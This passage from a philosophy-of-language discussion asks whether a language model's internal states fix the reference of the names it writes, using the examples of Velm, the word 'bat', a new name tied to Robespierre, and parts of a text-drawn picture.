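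Some philosophers would supply the missing premise that names refer to things because speakers think of those things. *What Determines the Reference of Names?* (Pepp 2016) separates this thesis from the stronger claim that thinking of something requires a way to identify it. Under the weaker thesis alone, Luke could think of Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel. Applied to a model, the weaker thesis would make the content of internal states directly relevant to the reference of names, but only if having such a state amounts to thinking of something.

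Without the premise, a correct state can produce a false sentence, as the Velm example shows. Suppose the model's state has the function of tracking where texts place the town, as seemed likely after pre-training alone. The texts place Velm in the east, and so does the state, so the state is correct. The model then writes, "Velm is in the east." If the model's words inherit their reference from human writers, "Velm" refers to the town itself, and the sentence is false because the town is not in the east. The state is correct if it matches the texts, but the sentence is true only if it matches the town's actual location. Knowing what the state represents would therefore not be enough to tell us what the sentence means.

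The inference is more secure when the language gives a word more than one meaning. In English, "bat" can refer to an animal or a piece of equipment, and Sita's state of mind determines which one she means. If a model has a state that distinguishes the two, and that state leads it to write "bat", it is reasonable to say that the state determines the meaning too. The state would not have to connect the word to real bats, because the word already has that connection in English.

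A new name has no established meaning for the model to select, so its reference seems to depend more on the model's internal state. In the case of Marion Starlight, the state may add little. It might only equate the new name with "Robespierre", which has a history that leads to the man. The new name would then borrow its reference from the old one, much as a code name does, and a bibliotechnist could perhaps call that reference derivative.

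That reply doesn't work for the picture made of typed characters. Nobody has named its parts before, so no chain of human usage leads to them. But the model has just produced the picture as text and can process that text again as input, so its state for one part of the picture could track that part without relying on anyone's description. If a model called one corner of the picture "the Velm gate", and editing its state for that corner changed what it went on to say about the gate, the state would connect the name to the corner, as the history of human usage connects "Peano" to Peano.
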